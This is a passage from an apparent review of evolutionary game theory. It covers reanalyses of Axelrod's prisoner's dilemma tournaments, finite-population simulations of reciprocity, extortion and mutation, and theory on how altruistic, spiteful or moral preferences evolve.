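| Friedman | 473 | 307 | 207 | 507 |
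| Davis | 472 | 307 | 194 | 506 |

Without the two kingmakers, tit-for-tat drops from first to last among the eight. Its success also depended on the tournament format. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of these tournaments, against 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program. It did well against a mixed field but could not get ahead of other nice programs.

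In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) reported a second tournament, which tit-for-tat won again. The 62 entrants knew the results of the first tournament but not how long each game would last.

The final code for Axelrod's second tournament is lost, but the entrants' programs survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit-for-tat but can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Axelrod ran the tournament once, so he could easily have announced a different winner with different random numbers.

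The second field suited tit-for-tat. Its programs cooperated in 75% of moves, probably because many entrants had designed them with the first winner in mind. Knight and colleagues also tested the effect of adding up to four of 209 strategies from a modern software library. Tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time, depending on how many they added. When they added all 209, however, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, in sixteenth place, and tit-for-tat ranked below it. Even among the original programs, tit-for-tat fell out of the top ten when each move had a 1% chance of flipping by accident.

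### What wins in larger fields

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, looked for traits that do not depend on one particular field. They drew random fields of 3 to 195 strategies and ran about 45,600 tournaments, some with accidental moves and some in which any round might be the last. No strategy did best in all conditions. The successful ones tended to share five traits:

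- they were a little envious, so they sometimes took more than the partner;
- they were nice when games were long or free of accidents;
- they answered both cooperation and defection, retaliating readily in short games and forgiving more when there were accidents;
- they could be clever;
- they cooperated about as often as the field as a whole.

Axelrod had advised entrants against both envy and cleverness. The newer advice partly reflects the mix of opponents. In the tournament with 272 strategies, the leading programs cooperated with one another and exploited weaker ones. They could keep doing so because the weak programs stayed in for the whole tournament.

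*A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that ten of the top fifteen strategies in standard tournaments were trained automatically against strategies in the same library. This gave them an advantage over tit-for-tat, which nobody had tuned to this field and which typically finished about a third of the way down. When the chance of the game ending reached about 10% per round, strategies that mostly defect took the top places.

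The most extreme case of a result that depended on which programs were entered came in 2004, at a twentieth-anniversary tournament with 233 entries. Glynatsi and Knight recount that a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another and gave up points to raise a teammate's score. The team's programs took the top three places.

Recognition helps in evolving populations as well. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) put 164 strategies into simulated populations two at a time. The best invaders were strategies trained to maximise their total payoff, while the strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that let them recognise their own kind.

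### Simulating a finite population

A population simulation starts with N players, each with a strategy, and repeats two steps. In the first, players meet and collect payoffs. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), for example, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak had everyone play everyone else and used each player's average payoff.

In the second step, players revise their strategies. With a small probability μ, the mutation rate, a player adopts a new strategy at random. Otherwise the player picks a random role model and copies that player's strategy with probability

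1/[1 + e^(−β(π_R − π_F))],

where π_R is the role model's payoff and π_F is the player's own. The number β is the intensity of selection. If β = 0, payoffs are irrelevant and the player in effect tosses a coin. If β = 10, the player copies a role model who earns 0.1 more 73% of the time, and one who earns 0.1 less 27% of the time. Worse strategies can therefore spread by luck, particularly when N is small.

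Many studies simplify the analysis by assuming that mutation is extremely rare. Each newcomer's descendants then either take over or die out before the next newcomer arrives, so nearly everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time. To calculate how much time the population spends with each strategy, researchers need only the probabilities that a single newcomer of one type takes over a population of another.

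### Why one third

In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) proved that, under weak selection in a large population, a single newcomer is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone if and only if its type would out-earn the residents when it made up one third of the population.

The fraction comes from how a rare type's numbers change. When selection is weak, the newcomers' share x wanders almost at random, and most lineages die out early. Selection therefore has more opportunity to act when x is small. For a lineage that starts with one individual, the payoff comparison at share x carries a weight proportional to 1 − x, and the average share under these weights is

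∫x(1 − x)dx ÷ ∫(1 − x)dx = (1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The payoff gap between the types changes in a straight line as x changes, so its weighted average equals the gap at x = 1/3.

Tit-for-tat's threshold against defectors, c(1 − δ)/[δ(b − c)], is below one third when δ > 3c/(b + 2c), which is 0.6 for b = 3 and c = 1. With these values, tit-for-tat can resist rare defectors if games last more than 1.5 rounds on average, but selection helps a lone tit-for-tat player take over a population of defectors only if they last more than 2.5.

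Even then, tit-for-tat may gain only a slight advantage. Baek and colleagues simulated a population of 100 and found that a single tit-for-tat player took over from defectors with a probability of 0.013, compared with 0.01 by chance alone.

### Cycles

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, modeled finite populations whose members could always defect, always cooperate or play tit-for-tat. The population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. For some parameter values, it spent almost all of its time at tit-for-tat, even though universal defection was the only state in which any change of strategy would lower a player's payoff.

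How long each stage lasts depends on the assumptions. Baek and colleagues allowed players to make mistakes, which gives unconditional cooperators an advantage over tit-for-tat. In their example, the population spent 61.9% of its time in universal defection. They argue that this is because a single newcomer can get ahead among tit-for-tat players or unconditional cooperators, but it takes two tit-for-tat players to get ahead among defectors.

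Cooperation did better when Baek and colleagues allowed all 16 memory-one strategies that do not randomise. When c/b was low, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy, accounting for 26% of the time, compared with 11% for always-defect. When c/b exceeded one half, defectors could exploit win-stay, lose-shift, which fell to 8%, and always-defect became the most common at 27%.

A larger population does not by itself sustain cooperation. Tkadlec and colleagues proved that if players can defect, cooperate unconditionally or play generous tit-for-tat, and mutation is extremely rare, a large population spends almost all of its time in defection. It leaves defection only if the descendants of one reciprocator reach a fixed share of the population while selection works against them. The probability of that falls exponentially as the population size N grows, while the probability of drifting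 from reciprocity to unconditional cooperation falls only in proportion to 1/N.

### Extortion in small populations

Population size also decides whether extortion pays. When the extortioner and the generous player of the earlier example meet, they average 4/3 and 2/3, while two generous players average 2 each and two extortioners 0. If i of the N players are generous, the average payoffs are

generous: [2(i − 1) + (2/3)(N − i)]/(N − 1)

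extortioner: (4/3)i/(N − 1).

The generous player's lead is (2N/3 − 2)/(N − 1), whatever the value of i. It is negative for two players, zero for three and positive for any larger population. If an extortioner takes χ times the partner's surplus and faces an equally generous opponent, the same calculation puts the generous player ahead when N > χ + 1. An extortioner who takes 50 times the partner's surplus could therefore come out ahead in a population of 40, though both extortioners and their neighbours would earn little.

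This agrees with *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, in which Hilbe and colleagues found that small populations settled on low payoffs and large ones moved towards generosity. Small populations favour extortion because each partner is a large share of a player's competition. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, and separately Stewart and Plotkin, had already reached similar conclusions.

Extortioners nevertheless help cooperation get started. They neither gain nor lose against permanent defectors, so they can drift into a population of defectors. Once there, they reward anyone who cooperates with them. When Hilbe and colleagues barred extortioners from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size, and the largest populations almost never reached cooperation.

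A friendly rival avoids the trade-off by cooperating with copies of itself and never letting an opponent earn a higher average payoff than its own. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) argue that this strategy resists invasion at any population size and benefit-to-cost ratio. In their simulations, it overwhelmed other strategies across a range of conditions.

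### A little assortment, and payoffs that evolve

In all of these models, partners meet at random. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), van Veelen, García and colleagues relaxed this assumption and allowed strategies of almost any complexity. With random meetings, their simulated populations oscillated between cooperation and defection and spent more time in defection. A small amount of assortment produced high levels of cooperation, mostly through strategies that depend on the partner's behaviour.

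In the worked example, a little assortment is enough for tit-for-tat to spread among defectors. If players meet their own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise, a rare tit-for-tat player earns 20r − (1 − r) when δ = 0.9. This exceeds the defectors' payoff of zero when r > 1/21, or about 5%. Above that level, tit-for-tat gains from the start and no longer needs luck to reach its threshold of 1/18 of the population. Without repetition, rare cooperators would need rb > c, or r above 33%.

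Assortment also delays the return of defectors because it makes them meet one another more often. Without assortment, defectors can invade a tit-for-tat population once unconditional cooperators make up 63% of it. That threshold rises to 71% when r = 0.1 and 81% when r = 0.2. At r = 1/3, defectors cannot invade even if everyone cooperates unconditionally.

The payoffs may also change over time. An animal that puts more into helping may give a larger benefit at a larger cost. In *Collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let benefits and costs evolve along with strategies. When larger benefits came with larger costs, cooperation often collapsed, and the average payoff could fall even while the reward for mutual cooperation was rising.

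Suppose b rises from 3 to 5 while c rises from 1 to 2.6. Mutual cooperation then yields 2.4 per round instead of 2. But b is now less than twice c, so permanent defectors can exploit win-stay, lose-shift, and a population that depended on this strategy would lose its protection against them even though cooperation had become more valuable.

### Large populations with frequent mutation

Tkadlec and colleagues questioned the assumption that mutation is rare, partly because people in experiments try out new behaviour far more often than this assumption allows. They studied populations of 100 and 200 players who played the donation game and responded only to their partner's last move. When c/b was above one half, players cooperated little if mutation was very rare, but a great deal if the mutation rate was 1%. The best mutation rates for cooperation in a population of 100 were between 1% and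 3%, or between 3% and 5% if players also remembered their own last move.

They traced the effect in a simpler model with defectors, unconditional cooperators and slightly generous tit-for-tat players, with c/b = 0.7. At mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, players cooperated about 90% of the time. Below 0.4%, almost everyone defected almost all the time.

In August 2026, Nowak scaled this up to populations of up to 100,000. To make that feasible, each player chooses one random partner per generation instead of playing everyone else. Players may also be chosen by others, so each plays two games on average. All players then revise their strategies using the copying rule above, with the payoff difference halved. Raising the number of chosen partners from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.

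He also changed how new strategies arise. A memory-one strategy has four probabilities of cooperating, and a memory-two strategy, which looks back two rounds, has 16. Tkadlec and colleagues had drawn new probabilities evenly between 0 and 1. In Nowak's standard version, each probability has a one-in-three chance of being within 0.0001 of 0 and the same chance of being within 0.0001 of 1, and is otherwise drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The small gaps leave room for occasional slips.

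Nowak applied this process to 289 games. He set R = 1 and P = 0 and varied S and T widely, which produced prisoner's dilemmas and three other kinds of game: snowdrift games, in which a player does best by doing the opposite of the partner; stag hunts, in which a player does best by matching the partner; and harmony games, in which a player always does best by cooperating.

With 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.01%, payoffs remained low in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, memory-one players reached the maximum average payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and harmony games, but not in most snowdrift games. Memory-two players' payoffs, averaged over ten runs, reached the maximum in all 289 games. These players took turns in games where doing so paid more than steady cooperation.

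The effect of population size is clearest in donation games where the cost of helping (c) is nearly as large as the benefit (b). At c/b of about 0.95, memory-two players achieved 54% cooperation in a population of 100, 97% in 1,000 and 99% in 10,000. Nowak's result for 100 players agrees with that of Tkadlec and colleagues, who found hardly any cooperation at high costs in populations of that size. Memory-one players in large populations sustained high cooperation up to c/b = 0.997, but cooperation collapsed at 0.998.

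### The Hold-trap

Memory-one players have difficulty in many snowdrift games that reward taking turns. Suppose T = 5, S = 3, R = 1 and P = 0. Two players who swap roles every round average 4 each. They could average the same by keeping their roles for a long time, until an accidental move reshuffles them, provided they then quickly settle into opposite roles again.

Players who hold their roles in this way are vulnerable to a stubborn variant. After both players make the same move, the original type tosses a coin, while the stubborn type keeps defecting and so nearly always gets the role with the payoff of 5. But when two stubborn players meet, both keep defecting until one makes a mistake. They spend about half of a long game in mutual defection and average only 2. Role-swappers would do better but cannot invade a population that has settled on this inefficient way of holding roles. Nowak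 calls this the Hold-trap.

Swapping is stable once it is common. When Nowak started the simulation with swappers, memory-one players reached the maximum in every game. Starting from random strategies leads to the trap because holding earns more than swapping against random opponents. Memory-two players escape it because they have versions of both holding and swapping that are efficient and stable.

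### How size and mutation protect cooperators

Two things keep a population cooperative in these simulations. Defection has to be easy to leave and cooperation hard to lose.

Frequent mutation helps reciprocators get started among defectors. A population of 100 with a mutation rate of 0.01% gets one new strategy every 100 generations on average, so a tit-for-tat player usually arrives alone among defectors. A population of 1,000 with a rate of 1% gets ten every generation, so reciprocators have a much better chance of meeting each other. Nowak found that, at c/b = 0.95, periods of defection lasted around 100,000 generations when mutation was very rare and a few hundred when the rate was about 0.5%.

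Cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards helping unconditionally. A steady supply of new defectors works against that drift. In the ten-round example, an unconditional cooperator who meets a defector loses 10, while a tit-for-tat player loses only 1. If 1% of players are defectors, tit-for-tat players therefore earn 0.09 more on average than unconditional cooperators.

In a small population, mutation introduces newcomers irregularly, and luck can easily overwhelm the small advantage they create. With a mutation rate of 1%, a population of 100 has no newcomers in 37% of generations, while a population of 1,000 has none in only about one generation in 23,000. Nowak's measurements fit this account. In a population of 100, more mutation always shortened periods of cooperation. In a population of 1,000, a rate of about 0.03% lengthened them to around 50,000 generations, two and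 a half times as long as with very rare mutation.

Mutation rates above about 5% also hurt cooperation, because mutants arrived faster than selection could remove the worse ones. Very strong selection hurt it too, because a population of defectors then eliminated reciprocators before they could gather.

### How far the result reaches

The results depend heavily on how new strategies are chosen. When Nowak drew the probabilities evenly instead of favouring extremes, the process solved few of the 289 games. One memory-one newcomer in 81 plays tit-for-tat, apart from rare slips, under the biased scheme, but only one in 100 million has all four probabilities within 0.01 of it under even drawing. Tkadlec and colleagues did not need the bias because their main model had only two probabilities to get right and ran for at least a billion updates.

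The bias therefore seems to help mainly by making useful strategies common enough to find in the time available. It still has to match how new strategies arise in reality. People may well consider simple rules such as "always return a favour" more readily than "return 63% of favours". But genetic mutations often change behaviour only slightly, and Nowak notes that two earlier studies found less cooperation when newcomers stayed closer to the strategies they came from.

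The copying rule matters too. *Evolutionary processes that resolve cooperative dilemmas* examines a simpler process in which a resident strategy faces one random challenger at a time and a formula determines which stays. If the formula treats both alike and rewards a strategy for doing well against itself, any memory-one strategy that random challengers cannot displace earns the maximum payoff. In simulations, some formulas that treat the two less evenly also led to the maximum, including the one-third comparison. A formula based only on whether a single challenger would out-earn the residents falls just outside that group.

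Finally, Nowak's players have long relationships and rarely slip. Most of his games never end. He found essentially the same results in games with a 0.1% chance of ending after each round, but these still last 1,000 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat needs δ > c/b, which means more than 20 expected rounds at c/b = 0.95 and more than 333 at 0.997. When slips were as common as 1 in 100, players no longer reached the maximum in some games.

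These relationships are no shorter in a larger population. Someone in a population of 100,000 still plays about two games per generation, each with a single partner throughout. This differs greatly from a large society in which people seldom meet the same partner again.

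## What proofs show about the survival of unselfish preferences

The reciprocators in the simulations needed long relationships with one partner. Someone who cares about a partner's payoff can help even in a single meeting, but helping still lowers the helper's own payoff, and the satisfaction of helping doesn't lead to more offspring. Economists have worked out when such a motive can still survive.

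### Inheriting a preference

In the indirect evolutionary approach, individuals inherit a preference that leads them to a strategy, rather than inheriting the strategy itself as in ordinary evolutionary game theory. In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) trace the approach to Güth and Yaari (1992) and credit Frank (1987) with an early contribution. Frank asked whether a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience.

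The models work in two steps. First, individuals meet and play a Nash equilibrium of the game, valuing outcomes according to their own preferences. Then the material payoffs of their actions determine which preferences spread. Behaviour adjusts quickly, while preferences change slowly. To be evolutionarily stable, a preference must pass the same test as a strategy, but in every equilibrium that residents and newcomers might play.

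People whose preferences lead to the same actions earn the same payoffs, so the theorems mostly deal with newcomers who act differently from the residents. In a single round of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a person with α = 0.2 defects just as a selfish person does, so selection neither favours nor removes this mild concern for others.

Alger and Weibull conclude from the literature that selection favours pure self-interest only if preferences are hidden and the population is large and well mixed. If any of these conditions fails, other motives can do better, though not always kind ones.

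### When players can see each other's preferences

Suppose everyone is selfish, and a few newcomers arrive who enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake. Mutual cooperation gives them a material payoff of 2, but they value it at 4. They value every other outcome at its material payoff, so exploiting a cooperator is worth 3 to them. Everyone can see everyone else's preferences. A newcomer defects against a selfish partner, who is sure to defect. Two newcomers can both cooperate, since each prefers 4 to 3.

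If newcomers make up a share ε of a large well-mixed population and cooperate with each other, they average 2ε while selfish players average 0. They are ahead however small their share, whereas tit-for-tat players needed a share of 1/18. The newcomers could also settle on defecting with each other, and then they would tie with the selfish players.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) generalised this argument to two-player games with a finite number of actions. Alger and Weibull report their proof that, when preferences are visible, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give everyone more if everyone used it. An efficient outcome is stable if its strategy is also the only best reply to itself in material payoffs.

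Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not meet that further condition, because a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. It can still be stable, but only if the residents are strict. The newcomers in the example are too lenient, because they are willing to cooperate with anyone who cooperates at least half the time. A visitor who cooperates exactly half the time can average 2.5 against them, more than the 2 they get from each other. To prevent this, they would have to stop cooperating with anyone who does not always cooperate.

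A visible preference can also pay by changing how selfish people behave. Suppose two partners each choose how much effort to make, and someone who puts in x while the partner puts in y earns

(6 − x)x + xy/2.

Suppose each partner's effort raises the return on the other's. Two selfish partners put in 4 each and earn 16 each. If one partner is instead an altruist who gives the other's payoff a third as much weight as their own (α = 1/3), the altruist puts in 4.36 and the selfish partner, anticipating this, puts in 4.09. The altruist then earns 16.07, which is less than the selfish partner's 16.74 but more than the 16 that selfish people earn with one another. While altruists are rare, nearly all selfish people are paired with each other, so altruists earn more on average and altruism spreads. Once everyone has α = 1/3, they each put in 4.5 and earn 16.88, while a lone selfish newcomer earns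 only 16.74.

Bester and Güth (1998) found the stable degree of altruism for this kind of game. If a player puts weight w on the partner's payoff and 1 − w on their own, and the last term of the payoff is kxy, the stable value of w is k/2. An altruist who adds α times the partner's payoff to their own has w = α/(1 + α), so α = 1/3 corresponds to w = 1/4.

The share is negative when k is negative, meaning that one partner's effort lowers the return on the other's. Spite that the partner can see then raises a person's own earnings. A spiteful person works harder than a selfish one would, because the extra effort hurts the partner. The partner responds by working less, which raises the return on the spiteful person's effort. Bolle and Possajennikov pointed out in 2000 that Bester and Güth had excluded spite by assumption. Alger and Weibull suggest that hunting big game, where one hunter's effort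 makes another's more useful, could have supported more altruism than gathering scarce food, where each person's effort leaves less for the others to find.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed in *What to maximize if you must* (2007) that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion, some distortion of a player's preferences increases that player's earnings. A selfish player has already chosen the effort that earns the most, so changing it slightly barely reduces those earnings. The partner's response, however, usually affects them in proportion to the size of the change. A small enough distortion in the right direction therefore brings a net gain. The argument applies only when players can adjust their actions by small amounts. In the donation game, where a player either helps or does not, a slight concern for the partner changes nobody's behaviour.

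The distortion that the theorem shows to be profitable need not be benevolent. In a hawk-dove game, two hawks fight and get −1 each, a hawk takes 4 from a dove who gets nothing, and two doves get 2 each. Two selfish players each play hawk with probability 2/3 and average 0.67. A newcomer who is visibly determined to fight gets 4 from every selfish partner, because the partner's best reply is to play dove. Banerjee and Weibull (1995) showed that these fighters can coexist stably with selfish players. With these payoffs, fighters spread until they make up 10/13 of the population, and everyone then averages 0.15.

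### Conditional cooperation from a fixed concern for others

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulated populations in which individuals inherit only the weight w. The individuals see each other's weights and choose equilibrium actions in one-shot games.

Consider a player's best reply in the prisoner's dilemma. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives both players R, which the player values at R. Defecting is worth (1 − w)T + wS. The player therefore prefers to cooperate when

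w > (T − R)/(T − S).

If the partner defects, cooperating is worth (1 − w)S + wT and defecting is worth P, so the player prefers to cooperate when

w > (P − S)/(T − S).

(Salahshour and Couzin print the second inequality the wrong way round at one point, but they classify players correctly.)

In the donation game, both thresholds equal c/(b + c), because helping costs c and brings the partner b whatever the partner does. With b = 3 and c = 1, anyone with w above 1/4 always helps and anyone below it never does. Visibility gives these altruists no advantage, because they cannot help one another without also helping the selfish.

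The thresholds differ in other prisoner's dilemmas. If T − R is smaller than P − S, a player loses less by cooperating with a cooperator than by cooperating with a defector. The threshold for cooperating with a cooperator is then lower, and a player whose w lies between the two thresholds cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. This conditional cooperation comes from a moderate, constant concern for the partner's payoff, and requires no rule about returning favours or memory of the partner. If T − R is larger than P − S, players between the thresholds help defectors and exploit cooperators.

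Salahshour and Couzin set T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0 and varied R. The second threshold is then 0.2, and the first, 1 − R/5, falls below it when R exceeds 4. Take R = 4.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.1 and 0.2, and a conditional cooperator with w = 0.15. Two such players could both cooperate or both defect, but the simulations assume that they play the mixed equilibrium, in which each cooperates half the time. The material payoffs to the player choosing the row are these:

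| | Partner is selfish | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 1 | 2.63 | 4.5 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Conditional cooperators can invade a selfish population, since they lose nothing to selfish players and gain from one another. Unconditional cooperators then do even better, because conditional cooperators always cooperate with them but often fail to cooperate with each other. Selfish players earn 5 from unconditional cooperators, so they return once unconditional cooperators are common. All three types would earn the same, about 3.1, in a population with 31% selfish players, 16% conditional cooperators and 53% unconditional cooperators.

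The simulation results matched this reasoning. In populations of 10,000 that began with only selfish players, altruism and cooperation spread when R was above 4, and the three types replaced one another in cycles. When R was below 4, selfish players out-earned the rest. The results barely changed when players met only their neighbours on a grid. In smaller populations, one type could take over by chance, so periods of high and low cooperation alternated.

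The limit at R = 4 depends on which motives can arise. A taste for mutual cooperation, like that of the newcomers who valued it at 4, can invade a selfish population in any prisoner's dilemma if it is visible and strong enough. A fixed weight on the partner's payoff can invade only when T − R is smaller than P − S. Other researchers have studied people whose concern for a partner depends on how much that partner cares about others. Such people can withhold help from the selfish even in the donation game.

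### When preferences are hidden

All these gains arose because others could see a player's preferences and react to them. If nobody can see preferences, people can respond only to what they expect of the population as a whole. A rare newcomer in a large, well-mixed population meets almost nobody but residents, who treat the newcomer as they treat each other. Selfish residents already play a best reply to each other in material terms, so a newcomer who acts differently cannot earn more. If the residents' preferences lead them to play anything other than a material best reply, some newcomer can earn more by playing one.

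When preferences are hidden, an altruist with α = 1/2 in the donation game receives help exactly as often as a selfish person but gives up 1 unit of payoff in every meeting to help others. Alger and Weibull report that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved, for finite two-player games, that any stable population with hidden preferences behaves as selfish players would in equilibrium. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) proved a similar result for a class of games in large enough finite populations.

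These theorems show that selection removes behaviour that lowers earnings, but unselfish motives can survive if they don't lower earnings. Suppose two people earn 2 each if both choose X, 1 each if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. A population of selfish people may settle on either choice. Where the custom is X, someone who chooses X on principle earns as much as everyone else. Even where self-interest prevails, people can still cooperate in long relationships, since a selfish player helps a tit-for-tat partner when the discount factor δ exceeds c/b, the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit.

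People can often guess at each other's motives without being certain. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed that self-interest need not prevail when others observe preferences imperfectly. Suppose each player sees the partner's preference with probability p, independently of whether the partner sees theirs. When one of the newcomers who value mutual cooperation at 4 recognises another, they can't be sure the recognition is mutual. Cooperating is worthwhile for them only if the partner cooperates at least half the time, so p must be at least 1/2. Two newcomers then average 2p each. If they valued mutual cooperation more, they would cooperate at a lower p.

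### When like meets like

A rare preference can also spread when nobody can see anyone else's preferences, if its carriers meet each other more often than they would by chance. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) worked out which preference is stable under these conditions in a large population.

Write π(y, x) for the material payoff of someone who plays y against a partner who plays x. Nearly everyone plays x, and a rare newcomer type plays y. With assortment r, a newcomer meets another newcomer with probability r and a resident otherwise, and so averages

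(1 − r)π(y, x) + rπ(y, y).

Residents almost always meet each other and earn π(x, x). They are safe if no y gives newcomers a higher average payoff than that. Setting y equal to x makes the newcomers' average exactly π(x, x), so residents are safe if y = x maximizes that average. People whose utility function is the formula for that average will choose such an x when they play against each other. They put weight 1 − r on their own payoff given what the partner does, and weight r on what they would earn if the partner did the same as they do.

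Alger and Weibull call people with this kind of utility Homo moralis, because the second part resembles Kant's principle of acting only in ways one could want everybody to act. When r = 0, that part disappears, leaving pure self-interest. When r = 1, a person does what would be best if both did it. Homo moralis with weight r is stable against every type that would act differently. Any type whose members settle on a single different strategy among themselves can be invaded, as long as someone committed to a better strategy can appear. The residents do not need to know about assortment or intend to benefit their group. They resist invasion because their preference leads them to the strategy that would be best for an invader.

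In the donation game, someone who switches from defecting to cooperating loses c on the selfish part of this utility and gains b − c on the moral part. Cooperating is therefore better when r(b − c) > (1 − r)c, which simplifies to rb > c. Rare cooperators spread under the same condition in the assorted populations considered earlier. With b = 3 and c = 1, Homo moralis cooperates when r is above 1/3.

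The switch can also be gradual. When T, R, P and S are 7, 5, 3 and 2, Homo moralis never cooperates if r is below 1/4 and always does if r is above 2/3. In between, the probability of cooperation rises with r, reaching 2/3 at r = 1/2.

An altruist with α = r would make the same choice as Homo moralis in the donation game, but the two can choose differently in other games. In one such game, two people earn 2 each if both play a, 1 each if both play b, and nothing if their choices differ. If everyone plays b, an altruist stays with b, however much they care about the other person, because switching alone would reduce both payoffs to zero. Homo moralis values switching at 2r and staying at 1, and so switches to a if r is above 1/2. A population of such people therefore cannot get stuck on b.

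Family ties are one source of assortment. If a rare gene affects its carriers whether they inherit one copy or two, a carrier's sibling also has it with probability 1/2, so r = 1/2 in games between siblings. For recessive genes, Bergstrom (1995) derived a different mixture of motives, with weights of 3/5 on self-interest, 1/5 on the moral part and 1/5 on the sibling's payoff. Culture can also create assortment when people who learned their values from the same teacher deal mostly with each other.

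Assortment and visibility can also work together. Alger and Weibull report that if people see each other's altruism, the stable α equals r when neither partner's effort affects the return on the other's. It is higher when each partner's effort raises the return on the other's, and lower when it reduces that return. In their 2010 model, siblings produce food under uncertainty and may share it afterwards. The stable degree of altruism is lower in harsher environments, although sharing is more valuable there. People in harsh conditions work harder, so a slightly less altruistic newcomer whose own output is low can count on a sibling with food to share.

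Most of these models take r as given. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) instead lets people choose whom they interact with. If preferences are visible, a preference combining a liking for one's own kind with a concern for efficiency does well, because people who have it seek each other out and play efficiently. If preferences are hidden, sorting is harder, and a preference can prevail only if it includes a much stronger attachment to one's own kind, which the paper calls parochialism.

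### Why small populations can favour spite

In a small population, random meetings work slightly against rare types because nobody meets themselves. A lone newcomer meets only residents, while every resident has some chance of meeting the newcomer. A newcomer who harms partners therefore lowers the residents' average payoff but not the newcomer's own.

Huck and Oechssler studied a simple bargaining game with this property, which Alger and Weibull describe. Two people have 2 to divide. The proposer offers either an equal split or a small amount, say 0.1, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Each person plays once in each role. Suppose that everyone makes the small offer and that one newcomer refuses it out of resentment. As a responder, the newcomer gives up 0.1. As a proposer, the newcomer always gets 1.9, because everyone else accepts. The other N − 1 people each have a 1 in N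 − 1 chance of proposing to the newcomer and losing 1.9. The newcomer comes out ahead if

1.9/(N − 1) > 0.1,

which is true when N is below 20. In a population of ten, the newcomer earns 1.90 and the others average 1.79.

The same comparison holds however many refusers there are, so in a small population they keep spreading as long as proposers make small offers. At first, refusing is an advantage only because it hurts others, and all it does is destroy money. But once a proposer expects more than about 47% of partners to refuse, an equal split earns the proposer more, so the motive to refuse ends up enforcing fair offers. There is then nothing to refuse, and refusers earn as much as everyone else.

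In general, selection in a well-mixed population of N favours people who act as though they subtracted 1/(N − 1) of their partner's payoff from their own. That fraction is a ninth in a population of ten and about a thousandth in a population of 1,000. Small populations favoured extortion in the repeated dilemma for the same reason. Ok and Vega-Redondo proved that, in the games they studied, self-interest may be unstable in a small population, but above some population size it is stable against any hidden preference that leads to different behaviour.

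### Faking the signal

Visible preferences protect cooperators only if selfish people cannot imitate the signs of those preferences. In the population where people value mutual cooperation at 4 and recognise each other, a selfish impostor would earn 3 from every partner while genuine cooperators earn 2 from one another, so impostors would spread. The genuine type stops cooperating once fewer than half of those showing the sign are genuine, and everyone then earns nothing. A new sign could start the process again. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argued that evolution may produce an endless succession of signals and mimics, according to the survey in Ao and Wu (2026), *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*.

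One response is that some signals are hard to fake. Frank and others have proposed blushing and uncontrollable anger as examples. Hopkins (2014) modelled altruistic behaviour itself as the signal, which lowers the altruist's own payoff but attracts better partners.

In Heller and Mohlin's (2017) *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences. Greater cognitive sophistication directly reduces fitness, but more sophisticated players can sometimes mislead less sophisticated partners about their preferences and intentions. When no deception occurs, both players see each other's preferences. In this model, an outcome in which nobody randomises is stable essentially only if it is an efficient Nash equilibrium of the material game, and everyone in such a population has the same ability to deceive. Deception need not undermine such an outcome.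 If residents stick to their action whatever they believe about their partner, a deceiver can do no better than play the same action, and so gains nothing from the extra sophistication.

This answers the objection only for some games. Cooperation is stable in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is stable by this test, because the only Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, is inefficient. Heller and Mohlin also found stable populations in which people randomise, good and bad deceivers coexist, and some outcomes are not Nash equilibria.

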